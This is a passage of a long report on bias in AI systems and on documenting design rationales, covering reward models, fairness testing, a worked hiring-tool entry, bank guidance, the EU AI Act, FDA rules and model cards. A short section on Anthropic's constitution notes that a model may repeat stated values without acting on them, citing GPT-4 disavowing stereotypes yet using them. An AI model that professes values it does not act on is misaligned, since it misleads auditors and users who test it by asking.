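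The researchers then used the reward models to choose training examples for a version of Llama 3. With FsfairX, the average length of Llama's answers rose by about 20 percent. When they subtracted a small penalty for each character from FsfairX's scores, the answers became slightly shorter than before training. The prompts and candidate answers were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the reward. But answers also grew by 11 or 12 percent with GRM and INF, so longer answers alone don't prove that a reward model is biased. Some questions may deserve more detail. Shinoda and colleagues did not measure how much the raters preferred longer answers, so their results cannot show whether the reward models exaggerated that preference.

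The evidence on social bias is less direct. Li and colleagues measured how much models lean towards kind and socially approved answers. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that tuning increased the lean at four of the five sizes tested. Instruction tuning can include training on example answers as well as on raters' comparisons of answers, so the result shows when the bias entered but not whether raters' preferences caused it.

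Stereotypes about jobs seem to come mainly from training before instruction tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models link pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. Instruction tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but the same occupations were biased in the same direction before and after, with correlations above 0.98 for two of the model families. The correlations do not prove that one bias caused the other, and the paper does not claim that they do. But tuning strengthened most of the biases in Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring tests, so a developer who wants to know how it affected a particular bias has to test that bias before and after tuning.

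Raters' working conditions might also affect their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for hours may begin to prefer different answers, perhaps more comforting ones. If each rater's mood varied independently around a normal state, the effects would mostly cancel out over many comparisons. But if poor conditions shifted everyone's preferences in the same direction, more comparisons would not help, and high agreement between raters could hide the problem. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system. The effect would be hard to check for afterwards because available datasets usually omit raters' workload, breaks and earlier tasks.

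### Where to put the cut-off

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the plausible options for each choice, tries every combination and looks at the range of results. Simson and colleagues applied it to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine choices, including the type of model, whether it could use race or sex, how to group ages and incomes, and where to put the cut-off. This produced 61,440 combinations.

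Each combination received a fairness score, which is the largest gap between racial groups in either how often the model correctly predicts coverage or how often it wrongly predicts coverage. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the worst possible.

Fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly related to fairness, so many models that performed about equally well had very different fairness scores. Most of the variation came from the cut-off and from how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets. They divided it either at random or so that both sets had the same proportions of each race, of insured people, or of both. The division alone accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation, the cut-off alone for 8.1 percent, and the combination of the two for a further 31.3 percent.

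The effect of a cut-off on fairness depends on how the data are divided, so a developer cannot judge the cut-off alone. Classing only the lowest-scoring tenth of people as uninsured gave the least fair models when the researchers had balanced the two sets by insurance coverage. With every other way of dividing the data, the same cut-off gave the fairest models on average.

The full range from 0 to 1 probably overstates how much most people's treatment would change. The score depends on the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the data. Errors on a handful of people could push the score close to 1, and dividing the data differently changes which of those people are in the test set.

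Labels can also depend on a cut-off, because when 20 people disagree about whether a comment breaks a rule, the developer must decide how many votes make a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues found that, across a range of plausible cut-offs, asking people factual questions produced different labels from asking them about violations. A different cut-off would not have fixed the hospital tool either. At every cut-off above the median score, the tool selected fewer Black patients than a simulated selection without the health gap.

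### Which tests to report

Simson and colleagues also tested each finished model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied whether they compared every racial group separately or White people with everyone else, whether they kept or dropped small groups, and whether they used all the test data or only part of it, such as one county or only US citizens.

For 94.5 percent of the models, the fairness score moved by at least 0.9 depending on the test. One model, which the researchers picked because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.638 on a test that used all the data and kept the groups separate, and a perfect 0 on another. Small groups may again explain some of this variation, but it can still do harm, because combining all minorities into one group can hide poor treatment of one of them. A developer could try all 28 tests and publish the best score, which Simson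 and colleagues call fairness hacking, or could reach the same score in good faith by running one convenient test.

### What a developer can know without a comparison

Developers can report their choices truthfully if they keep records, but they usually can't tell how those choices affected the model's outputs without trying an alternative.

| Choice | What the developer can state | What takes a comparison |
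|---|---|---|
| Target | What the model predicts, and why | Who would gain or lose under another target |
| Data | Which inputs and people the data include | Whether an input improves predictions of the real outcome or only of the proxy |
| Labels | Who the labellers were, and the exact question | How much another question would change the model |
| Reward | Who compared the answers, and how training used their choices | Which of their tastes the model exaggerates |
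| Cut-off | Its value, and the reason for it | How it combines with the other choices |
| Tests | Every test the developer ran, with its result | How the model would score on tests that nobody ran |

The maker of the hospital tool could have truthfully written that the tool left out race, that cost was the standard prediction target in the industry, and that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients. Readers still would not have learned that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify.

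Some comparisons need little data or computation. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify the less biased target in the same kind of health data. Simson and colleagues found that testing a random 1 percent of their combinations, about 600 models, identified the most important choices almost as well as testing the full set, but ranked the minor ones poorly. Where the real outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group of people and using that data to check the choice of inputs.

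Few developers could afford comparisons that require training a large language model hundreds of times, but they can test a reward model on matched pairs of answers before using it, as Shapira's and Shinoda's teams did. Comparisons may also become impossible if nobody recorded the question that labellers answered or kept the model from before preference training.

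## How to write a rationale and literature review that can be checked

Developers can record how they built an AI system on standard forms such as datasheets and model cards. *FactSheets* (2018), by researchers at IBM, proposed a longer form for whole AI services, such as a fraud detector that a company rents to insurers. A developer who filled in all three honestly would preserve much of what an auditor needs, but most of the questions are about what the developer did rather than why.

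### What the standard forms ask

| Form | What it covers | Where it asks for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and upkeep | Why the dataset exists, why information is missing, why a sample is unrepresentative, how to split the data for training and testing |
| Model card | A model's intended use, data, test results and limits | Performance measures, cut-offs, the groups compared, the test data |
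| FactSheet | A service's purpose, performance, safety, security and history | Performance measures, whose data the supplier used, trade-offs between people's rights and business interests |

None of these forms includes a question about why a model predicts one thing and not another. In the hospital tool, that choice disadvantaged Black patients. A datasheet needs only a description of the label or target, so "annual medical cost" would have been a complete answer for the hospital tool. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, which means that a measure captures what the developer wants it to capture, though the datasheet may contain enough information to show that the measure doesn't.

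Where the forms do require a reason, a very thin one is enough. Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a model that detects smiles, and the only reason it gives for testing on celebrity photographs is "chosen as a basic proof-of-concept". *FactSheets* asks suppliers to justify their performance measures briefly, and the fictional fingerprint company in its example answers that it used the same measures as a 2002 benchmark. A supplier can also answer "Proprietary" when asked which algorithms it uses.

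A few less familiar formats require more detail. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, has developers justify the design for the task, describe the trade-offs if they considered other models, and explain how they selected the inputs. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) offers a template for recording design decisions about datasets and treats rejected alternatives as a normal part of engineering records. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) set out eight questions for developers to answer as they build a model, such as "What are good examples of desired behavior?", with a written justification for each answer. They suggest adding the answers to a model card, so developers who already publish cards could extend them.

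### The parts of an entry

A rationale is easiest to check if it has a separate entry for each choice that could change who gets selected, such as the target, the labels or the cut-off. Each entry needs six parts:

1. The choice, in enough detail for another team to repeat it.
2. The alternatives, with the reason for considering each one and the reason for rejecting it.
3. The evidence for the choice and the evidence against it.
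4. Who made the decision, and on what date.
5. The effect that the developer expects on each group of people.
6. A test that could show the choice to be wrong, when the developer will run it, and what happens if the choice fails.

Developers are most likely to leave out the last two parts. Enni and Assent compare their method to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before they run an experiment. If a developer never predicted how a choice would affect each group, they can describe almost any result as intended. The prediction also helps with debugging, because the developer can use it to tell a wrong design from a good design that was badly implemented.

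Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, add that an institution should say in advance what it will do if its justification fails. It might use the system for fewer purposes, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. Without such a commitment, a developer can get a bad test result and change nothing.

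The name matters because someone has to answer questions later. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (Alaghmandan and Streltchenko, 2024), written by two employees of Canada's bank regulator, describes how banks give each model an owner who is responsible for its data, methods and documents. The owner can't belong to the team that reviews the model.

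There is some evidence that written reasons help the people who inherit a system. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) summarises a controlled experiment in which individuals and teams revised software designs after the requirements changed. Those with a record of the original goals and alternatives made more effective decisions than those without one, but did not seem to be more efficient. The experiment concerned ordinary software and did not test whether outsiders could use the record to find bias.

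A record can have every required field and still give no reason for the decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records and ran them through a program that checks their format. The program rejected every version with a required field missing and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. Brandes then looked at 25 real notices in which online platforms explained why they had restricted a post or an account. In 18 of them, none of the free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model classified the notices and Brandes checked its work, so the exact count is uncertain.

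### A worked entry

Suppose a firm wants a tool that reads CVs and shortlists the applicants who would do the job best. It has no direct record of who would do best, so it trains a model to predict the rating that a new employee's manager gives after one year. As in the earlier example, the firm gets applications from town and country candidates. A weak entry might read:

> The model identifies high performers using first-year performance ratings, an established measure that appears widely in published research. We removed names and addresses from the data and took care to ensure fairness throughout.

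"Established" and "widely" describe how popular ratings are, and medical cost was a popular target too. The entry's claims could all be true, but it includes no alternative and no prediction. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists and asked how they knew their team had picked the "right" target. A reader could not answer that question from this entry.

A firm has plenty of alternatives to consider. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for exploring how the definition of a good employee affects fairness, mentions combining several managers' opinions, time to promotion, length of service and sales. A checkable entry for the same tool could look like this:

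| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | The model predicts whether a new employee's manager will give them 4 or 5 out of 5 after twelve months. |
| Alternatives | *Staying twelve months:* available for everyone, but good people also leave. *Sales:* available for only a fifth of jobs. *Work marked by assessors who don't know whose it is:* closest to what the firm wants, but it would delay the launch by nine months. |
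| Evidence for | Ratings exist for 4,000 past employees in every type of job. In 500 cases a second manager also gave a rating, and the two agreed on whether the employee deserved at least a 4 in 390. |
| Evidence against | 45% of town employees got a 4 or 5, against 38% of country employees, and nobody knows whether their work differed. Two managers may share a prejudice. The firm has no ratings for people it rejected. |
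| Who and when | The head of recruitment, on 3 March 2026, after seeing trial models and before the launch. The lead data scientist preferred marked work. |
| Expected effect | On last year's applications (5,000 from each group), the tool would shortlist 22% of town and 18% of country candidates. A trial model that predicted staying twelve months would shortlist 21% and 19%. |
| Test | By 1 September 2026, two outside assessors will mark anonymous work from 400 town and 400 country employees. If country employees get a 4 or 5 from their managers at least 7 points less often than town employees with the same marks, the firm will stop using ratings as the target. |

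Someone with access to the firm's records could check the table by counting the ratings and rerunning the trial models. The entry also states a drawback that the weak version omitted. By choosing ratings over length of service, the firm expects to shortlist 50 fewer country candidates a year (900 instead of 950). The impact ratio, which is the country rate divided by the town rate, would be 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82. That is barely above the 0.8 threshold that concerns US regulators, so a reader would know to monitor it.

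The 7-point threshold comes from the sample size. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points or more, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. If the firm had tested 40 people in each group, chance gaps of 20 points would have been common enough that almost no result could have counted against the ratings. An auditor should check the sample size, because a developer can promise a test so small that its system is almost certain to pass. Even with 400 people in each group, the test would usually miss a real gap of 4 points.

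The test also has two limitations. Mukundan and colleagues point out that ratings depend partly on supervision and on who gets favourable assignments. If managers gave country employees duller work, the outside assessors might rate that work lower too. And the test covers only people the firm hired. To learn about the others, the firm could interview a random sample of the applicants the tool would reject, hire the best and see how they do. An honest entry would mention both limitations even if the firm can't afford to fix them.

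### What published research can support

A literature review can show that a proxy has worked for a particular purpose. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible signs there, and a 2016 study found that software could detect it accurately, as judged against ophthalmologists' assessments. A developer of a similar tool could cite both facts to support the claim that a photograph can reveal the disease, but would need separate evidence to show that the tool should guide treatment at a particular clinic.

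Published research can also reveal known failures. The CV firm would learn from Mukundan and colleagues that its ratings measure managers' judgement as well as employees' work. It would learn from *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, to avoid two tempting remedies. Collecting more ratings would not help, because a model with more data only gets better at predicting a flawed target. A fairness test that treats the ratings as the truth would not help either, because the hospital tool would have passed a similar test on costs.

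A literature review can justify expecting a certain behaviour from a model, but the developer still has to test for it, because the review cannot show that the model learned what the papers describe. Enni and Assent give an example from image recognition. Researchers had assumed that a common type of neural network recognises objects by combining simple shapes into more complex ones. Experiments later showed that these networks relied heavily on texture when trained on a standard collection of photographs. A developer who had cited the earlier view in good faith would have described the model wrongly, even though the literature supported the rationale.

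A review can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. If twenty teams look for a link that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will appear to find it by chance, and a developer could cite only that team. In hiring, a vendor could quote the study in which most recent language models favoured Black-sounding names and leave out the one in which models disadvantaged Black men, or a critic could do the reverse. A developer can make selective citation harder by documenting the search in as much detail as Arnold and colleagues did, and by describing the strongest study against the choice. It also helps if someone with no stake in the product does a second search for contrary evidence.

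Alaghmandan and Streltchenko warn that the research itself may be wrong. They want universities to copy banks' documentation because many journals have had to retract papers with fabricated data or results that nobody could reproduce. A citation shows only where a claim came from, so a careful reviewer also notes whether anyone has repeated the finding.

Results often fail to transfer, too. Recruiters have long relied on published figures for how well interviews, tests and other methods predict job performance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that researchers have recently corrected such figures, and it cautions against treating them as fixed constants. It also notes that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. For each study it cites, a review should therefore state who took part, what the researchers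 measured, and how the developer's own case differs. The CV firm might write:

> Mukundan and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings reflect supervision and task allocation as well as performance. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate the size of the effect. We have not measured it in our firm.

This is less impressive than "widely supported by research", but it tells an auditor what to look into next.

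### Reasons written afterwards

Developers often write up their reasons for a decision after making it. The software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements (1986) defended a similar practice in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*. They argue that nobody designs software by reasoning step by step from a complete list of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important details emerge halfway through, and designers reuse old code to save money or want to try out a favourite idea. Parnas and Clements advise teams to write the documents that a rational process would have produced anyway. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a tidy proof that is very different from their first attempt, because readers want to understand the theorem and don't need to know how it was discovered.

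Parnas and Clements say the finished documents must be accurate and the team must record every alternative it considered, why it considered it and why it rejected it, so they were not recommending dishonesty. They describe a requirements document, written to demonstrate the method on a naval aircraft's software, that testers were still using extensively years later.

Their advice works well for a programmer who has to maintain the system, but part of it would mislead an auditor. When a change makes a design document out of date, they want the team to rewrite it as though the new design had been the original one. Suppose the CV firm's test finds an 11-point gap, and the firm switches to marked work. If it then rewrites the entry this way, the document will list marked work as the firm's choice and ratings as an alternative it considered. An auditor could not tell that the tool had sorted applicants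 by biased ratings for six months, or that some of those applicants might deserve a second look.

Brandes explains that American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not supply new ones. A record written later may be accurate, but Brandes points out that a reader can't tell it apart from a rationalisation.

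The simplest solution is to keep two documents: the clean, current description that Parnas and Clements had in mind, and a series of dated entries that nobody edits. Software teams already do this with architecture decision records, which are short notes on major decisions. When a team changes course, it marks the old note as superseded. *FactSheets* similarly proposes letting suppliers add test results but not remove them. Dates can still be false, and in a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. A firm can reduce suspicion of this by giving an outside party a copy of each entry on the day of the decision.

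Language models make it much easier to produce reasons after the fact. Researchers have explored using them to write model cards (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 2026) and design rationales (*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, 2025). A language model could usefully tidy a team's notes or point out an empty field. But if nobody recorded why the head of recruitment preferred ratings, a model can only produce a guess, which may read better than the real reason. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because filling in the form by hand makes the people who build a dataset think about their choices while they can still change them.

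### Fifteen years of bank guidance

Banks have probably documented models in this way the longest. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve set out its expectations in a letter known as SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The details were in an attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The attachment covered the models banks use to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses.

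In the attachment, regulators ask banks to document a model's design, theory and logic well, and expect all three to be "generally supported by published research and sound industry practice". The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and industry practice counts as support alongside research. Regulators also expect developers to compare their approach with alternatives and justify any proxies in the data. The documents must be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its assumptions and its limits. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko describe much the same contents as standard in financial institutions, including a literature review to support the choice of method.

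As well as documentation, the guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. It told banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to track how often staff overrode a model, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revising. If reviewers found significant deficiencies before first use, the bank was supposed to hold the model back or tightly restrict its use. For the CV tool, the equivalent would be a reviewer outside recruitment who could postpone the launch until the assessors had marked the 800 pieces of work.

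On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2, also titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It says that model development "involves significant subjectivity throughout its lifecycle", much as the 2011 text mentioned "a considerable amount of subjective judgment". More significantly, the new text no longer mentions published research. It still expects reviewers to assess and document the main design choices, assumptions and judgements. But it says evaluating the theory may matter for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate how a model uses its inputs, or to compare the model with other models.

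This makes sense for machine learning. A bank can cite economic theory for a formula that links income to default, but there may be no theory to explain a pattern that a model found among thousands of variables, as with the hypothetical lender that used social media data. Requiring published support might then only encourage the developer to find a paper that sounds relevant. This is my interpretation. The regulators attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and do not say that the old requirement had failed.

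They also loosened the guidance in other ways. It is now aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The section on documentation is two sentences long. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises the same loan applications for a bank officer. Banks are supposed to work out suitable controls for such tools themselves. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

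Banks' experience shows that large organisations can produce detailed rationales and have independent staff challenge them, but it provides much less evidence about bias. Neither guidance text reports whether better documentation led to fairer decisions, and both aim mainly to protect banks from bad models. The 2026 text defines model risk only in terms of "adverse financial consequences". A model that turned away creditworthy country borrowers might cost a bank very little, and a rationale that satisfied this guidance might never mention them. Anyone who adapts the banks' approach to hiring or health care would have to add the expected effect on each group to the rationale.

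### Statements of what a model should do

A general-purpose language model has no single target like a first-year rating, so its developer may instead publish a statement of how it should behave. For example, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company's announcement, "Claude's new constitution", says the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. Under the new constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

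This is a rationale because it gives a choice and a reason, and readers can argue with both. Someone might accept that models can have flawed values and still prefer a different order of priorities. It also gives outsiders a standard to test against. If a company says that its model should give the same salary advice to two candidates who differ only in gender, a tester can find out in an afternoon whether it does. A statement that the model should treat people fairly is harder to test, because almost any behaviour could be consistent with it.

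However, reasons for wanting a behaviour are different from reasons for expecting it. A complete rationale would also explain how the developer tried to train the behaviour into the model, which other methods it considered and what result would show that the training had failed. Nobody disputed the CV firm's aim of finding the best workers, but it was doubtful whether relying on managers' ratings would achieve it.

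Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, so the document helps shape the model. Its wording may matter, just as the wording of a question to labellers does, and an auditor would need to know which version was used to train each model. Training on the constitution also makes asking a model about its values an unreliable check. The model may learn to repeat the stated values without necessarily acting on them, much as GPT-4 rejected stereotypes when asked directly but relied on them when it assigned people to jobs.

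## What regulators require and developers publish

In most of the world, firms can choose whether to document the reasons behind their hiring tools. The European Union is making some of this documentation compulsory. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep a technical file. These include systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers, and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

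### The European technical file

An annex to the Act lists what the file must contain. The developer must describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", among them assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. The file must also state what the system optimises, which trade-offs the developer made, where the data came from, how people labelled them, and how the developer measured possible discrimination. Someone responsible must date and sign the test reports. The developer must finish the file before selling the system and keep it for ten years.

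Under these rules, the maker of the hospital tool would have had to write that its model predicted cost, and should have written that it assumed cost reflected patients' needs. An examiner who read that assumption might have thought to test it. But the annex doesn't require developers to list the alternatives they rejected or to cite published research on either side. The CV firm could comply without mentioning that length of service was a possible target, or that its lead data scientist preferred marked work.

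Few people can read the file. National authorities can demand it, and so can an independent assessor where the law requires one. But developers of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance, so an outsider may never read it. An employer that buys a hiring tool gets instructions for use, which cover the tool's accuracy and known risks. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the decision but can't see the file.

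The duty to keep a file was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

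Many tools will be exempt for longer. A developer that sells the first copy of a system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. A developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even if the system belongs to a listed use. It must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A hiring tool may therefore lawfully have no technical file for an auditor to inspect in 2028.

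The amendment does remove one obstacle to measuring bias. A firm can't compare shortlisting rates between ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such data. Developers and users of AI systems may now process it where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why they needed it and why other data, such as synthetic data, would not have worked. But this permission does not require employers, or developers of lower-risk systems, to look for bias.

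### General-purpose models

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build products on the model, and a public summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence can skip the first two, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the law.

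| Document | Who may read it | Must it give reasons for the design? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for a high-risk system | National authorities, and an independent assessor where required | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Instructions for a high-risk system | Organisations that use it | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | August 2025 |
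| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | No | August 2025 |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | No | August 2025 |

Of these five documents, the public can read only the summary of training content. The two that must explain the design go only to authorities and, in some cases, an independent assessor. This gives developers less reason to hide trade secrets or awkward findings, and it partly provides what Brundage and colleagues demanded, which was examiners with access to confidential material. But it works only if officials have the time and skill to ask for the right file. Equality bodies and similar authorities can also get documents, and in the European Union they now send their requests through the authority that supervises the market, which must answer without undue delay. Journalists and academics can't request documents this way, although they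 found many of the biases described so far.

### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but under a 2016 statute some software that advises clinicians does not count as a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information and make recommendations to health professionals, not patients. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

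The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs, why it is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that a clinician can judge whether these fit their own patients;
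- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

The recommendation applies to both simple and complex software, whether or not it is proprietary. Developers have a strong incentive to follow it because software that fails the test is subject to regulation as a device. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the details that matter most to the decision to come first. Few other documentation rules mention this.

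The FDA uses "basis" in a limited sense, though. It thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to a particular patient, but a developer can describe the method as machine learning, report the data and validation results, and still not explain how the model computes its predictions. Developers can also follow the guidance without explaining why they chose to predict one outcome rather than another, so the label of a tool that predicts cost need not mention the drawback of predicting cost.

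The test also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and they may not review a recommendation even when they can. The FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and excludes software for urgent decisions because clinicians have no time to review its recommendations. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify, but not software that predicts trouble within 24 hours. More time may not prevent overreliance. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment had four minutes per decision and still followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, although they had no explanation to review. The guidance says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, which could show whether clinicians notice a bad recommendation.

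The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess and monitor devices that use the technology (FDA, 2026).

### What model cards leave out

Most developers of published models still decide for themselves what to disclose. A 2024 survey by Weixin Liang and colleagues covered about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It found that developers usually filled in the section on training but were much less likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation.

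Later studies are smaller but look more closely at the content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered each subject in detail, mentioned it or left it out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models for safety-related words. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics.

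| Study | Sample | Limitations | Bias or fairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | Present in about 60% | Present in about 20% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 models, 498 with cards | No separate count; 75% had safety fields | Relevant words in 37% | No count |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 cards | Risks assessed in 6 | Largely overlooked | Largely overlooked |

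The samples and methods differ, so the drop from 60 to 37 percent does not mean that disclosure got worse. Both figures probably overstate how much the cards disclose. Chae and colleagues counted a model if they found a single relevant word, and they complain that many safety sections consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", unsupported by any test. An auditor cannot check such disclaimers. By contrast, more than 90 percent of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues graded described the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs.

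Puhlfürß and colleagues chose half of their cards from those that earlier studies had praised. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. Only one gave details of an audit, and none explained what the developer had done to make the model auditable.

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of which answers are better. Chae and colleagues report that model cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. This omission makes a bias especially hard to trace. If the trained model prefers female job applicants, a buyer can't tell whether the preference came from the developer's own raters or from the other model.

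### Two scores for the same company

The largest laboratories publish much more, often in system cards. How transparent they look depends on the questions asked. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search public sources on 50 models and grade each model by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most developers scored below 60 percent.

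Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. xAI scored 14, the joint lowest. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models.

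xAI could do so well on one list and so badly on the other because the lists reward different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of their 100 points to dangerous capabilities and safety tests. Only 3 points were for tests of fairness and bias, and the list has no item for the reasons behind a design, even though it uses the EU's technical file as a baseline. A company could score 97 without publishing a single bias test. Anyone who cites a transparency score as evidence about bias should first look up how many of its points have anything to do with bias.

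### Why developers disclose little

Common explanations for gaps in documentation are that documents cost money, reveal trade secrets, create legal risk, and go unread. The surveys examined documents and did not measure developers' motives, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

Documenting a model takes work. Mamirov and colleagues point out that someone has to run safety tests, track where data came from and update the documents with each version, and that the people who know these things work in different teams. They propose a common core of 20 to 30 fields for all high-impact models. According to the summary accompanying the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law now simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and some slightly larger ones. But shorter forms reduce only the writing, and a firm still has to compare its model's results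 between groups before it can report them.

Developers withhold some details of their data and training methods to protect trade secrets, but that is a weaker excuse for leaving out a rationale. A competitor learns little from reading that a hiring tool predicts managers' ratings, or that rural employees get good ratings less often. Where the details are valuable, a developer can show them in confidence to a regulator or auditor, as the AI Act requires, though the public then has to trust whoever read them.

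Legal risk is the most awkward of the four because it is greatest for the most honest firms. The CV firm predicted in its entry that using ratings would put 50 fewer country candidates a year on the shortlist than the alternative would. A rejected candidate's lawyer could use that prediction against the firm. The entry could also help the firm by showing that it considered other targets and set a date for dropping this one. But a firm that never measured the gap has no damaging prediction to hand over, so where documentation is voluntary, not measuring may look safer. A legal duty to measure, like the one in New York City's bias audit law for hiring software, removes this advantage.

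The evidence on readers is mixed. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how much its documentation covered safety and governance. But in *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers. Both results can be true, because Chae's sample contained only very popular models, and users may care a great deal about instructions but hardly at all about limitations.

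Popular models may also have better documentation because a well-funded laboratory can afford both a better model and a better card. Liang and colleagues tried to control for this by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. This suggests that a better card can attract users, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the section on bias. The people with the most reason to read that section, such as rejected applicants, don't download models.

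### Cards written by language models

If cost is the main obstacle, a language model could write the model card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested this on 48 models, using their papers, configuration files and other materials. Of the generated cards, 26 (54 percent) were entirely correct, and the other 22 had a median of one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or citations of sources that did not support the text.

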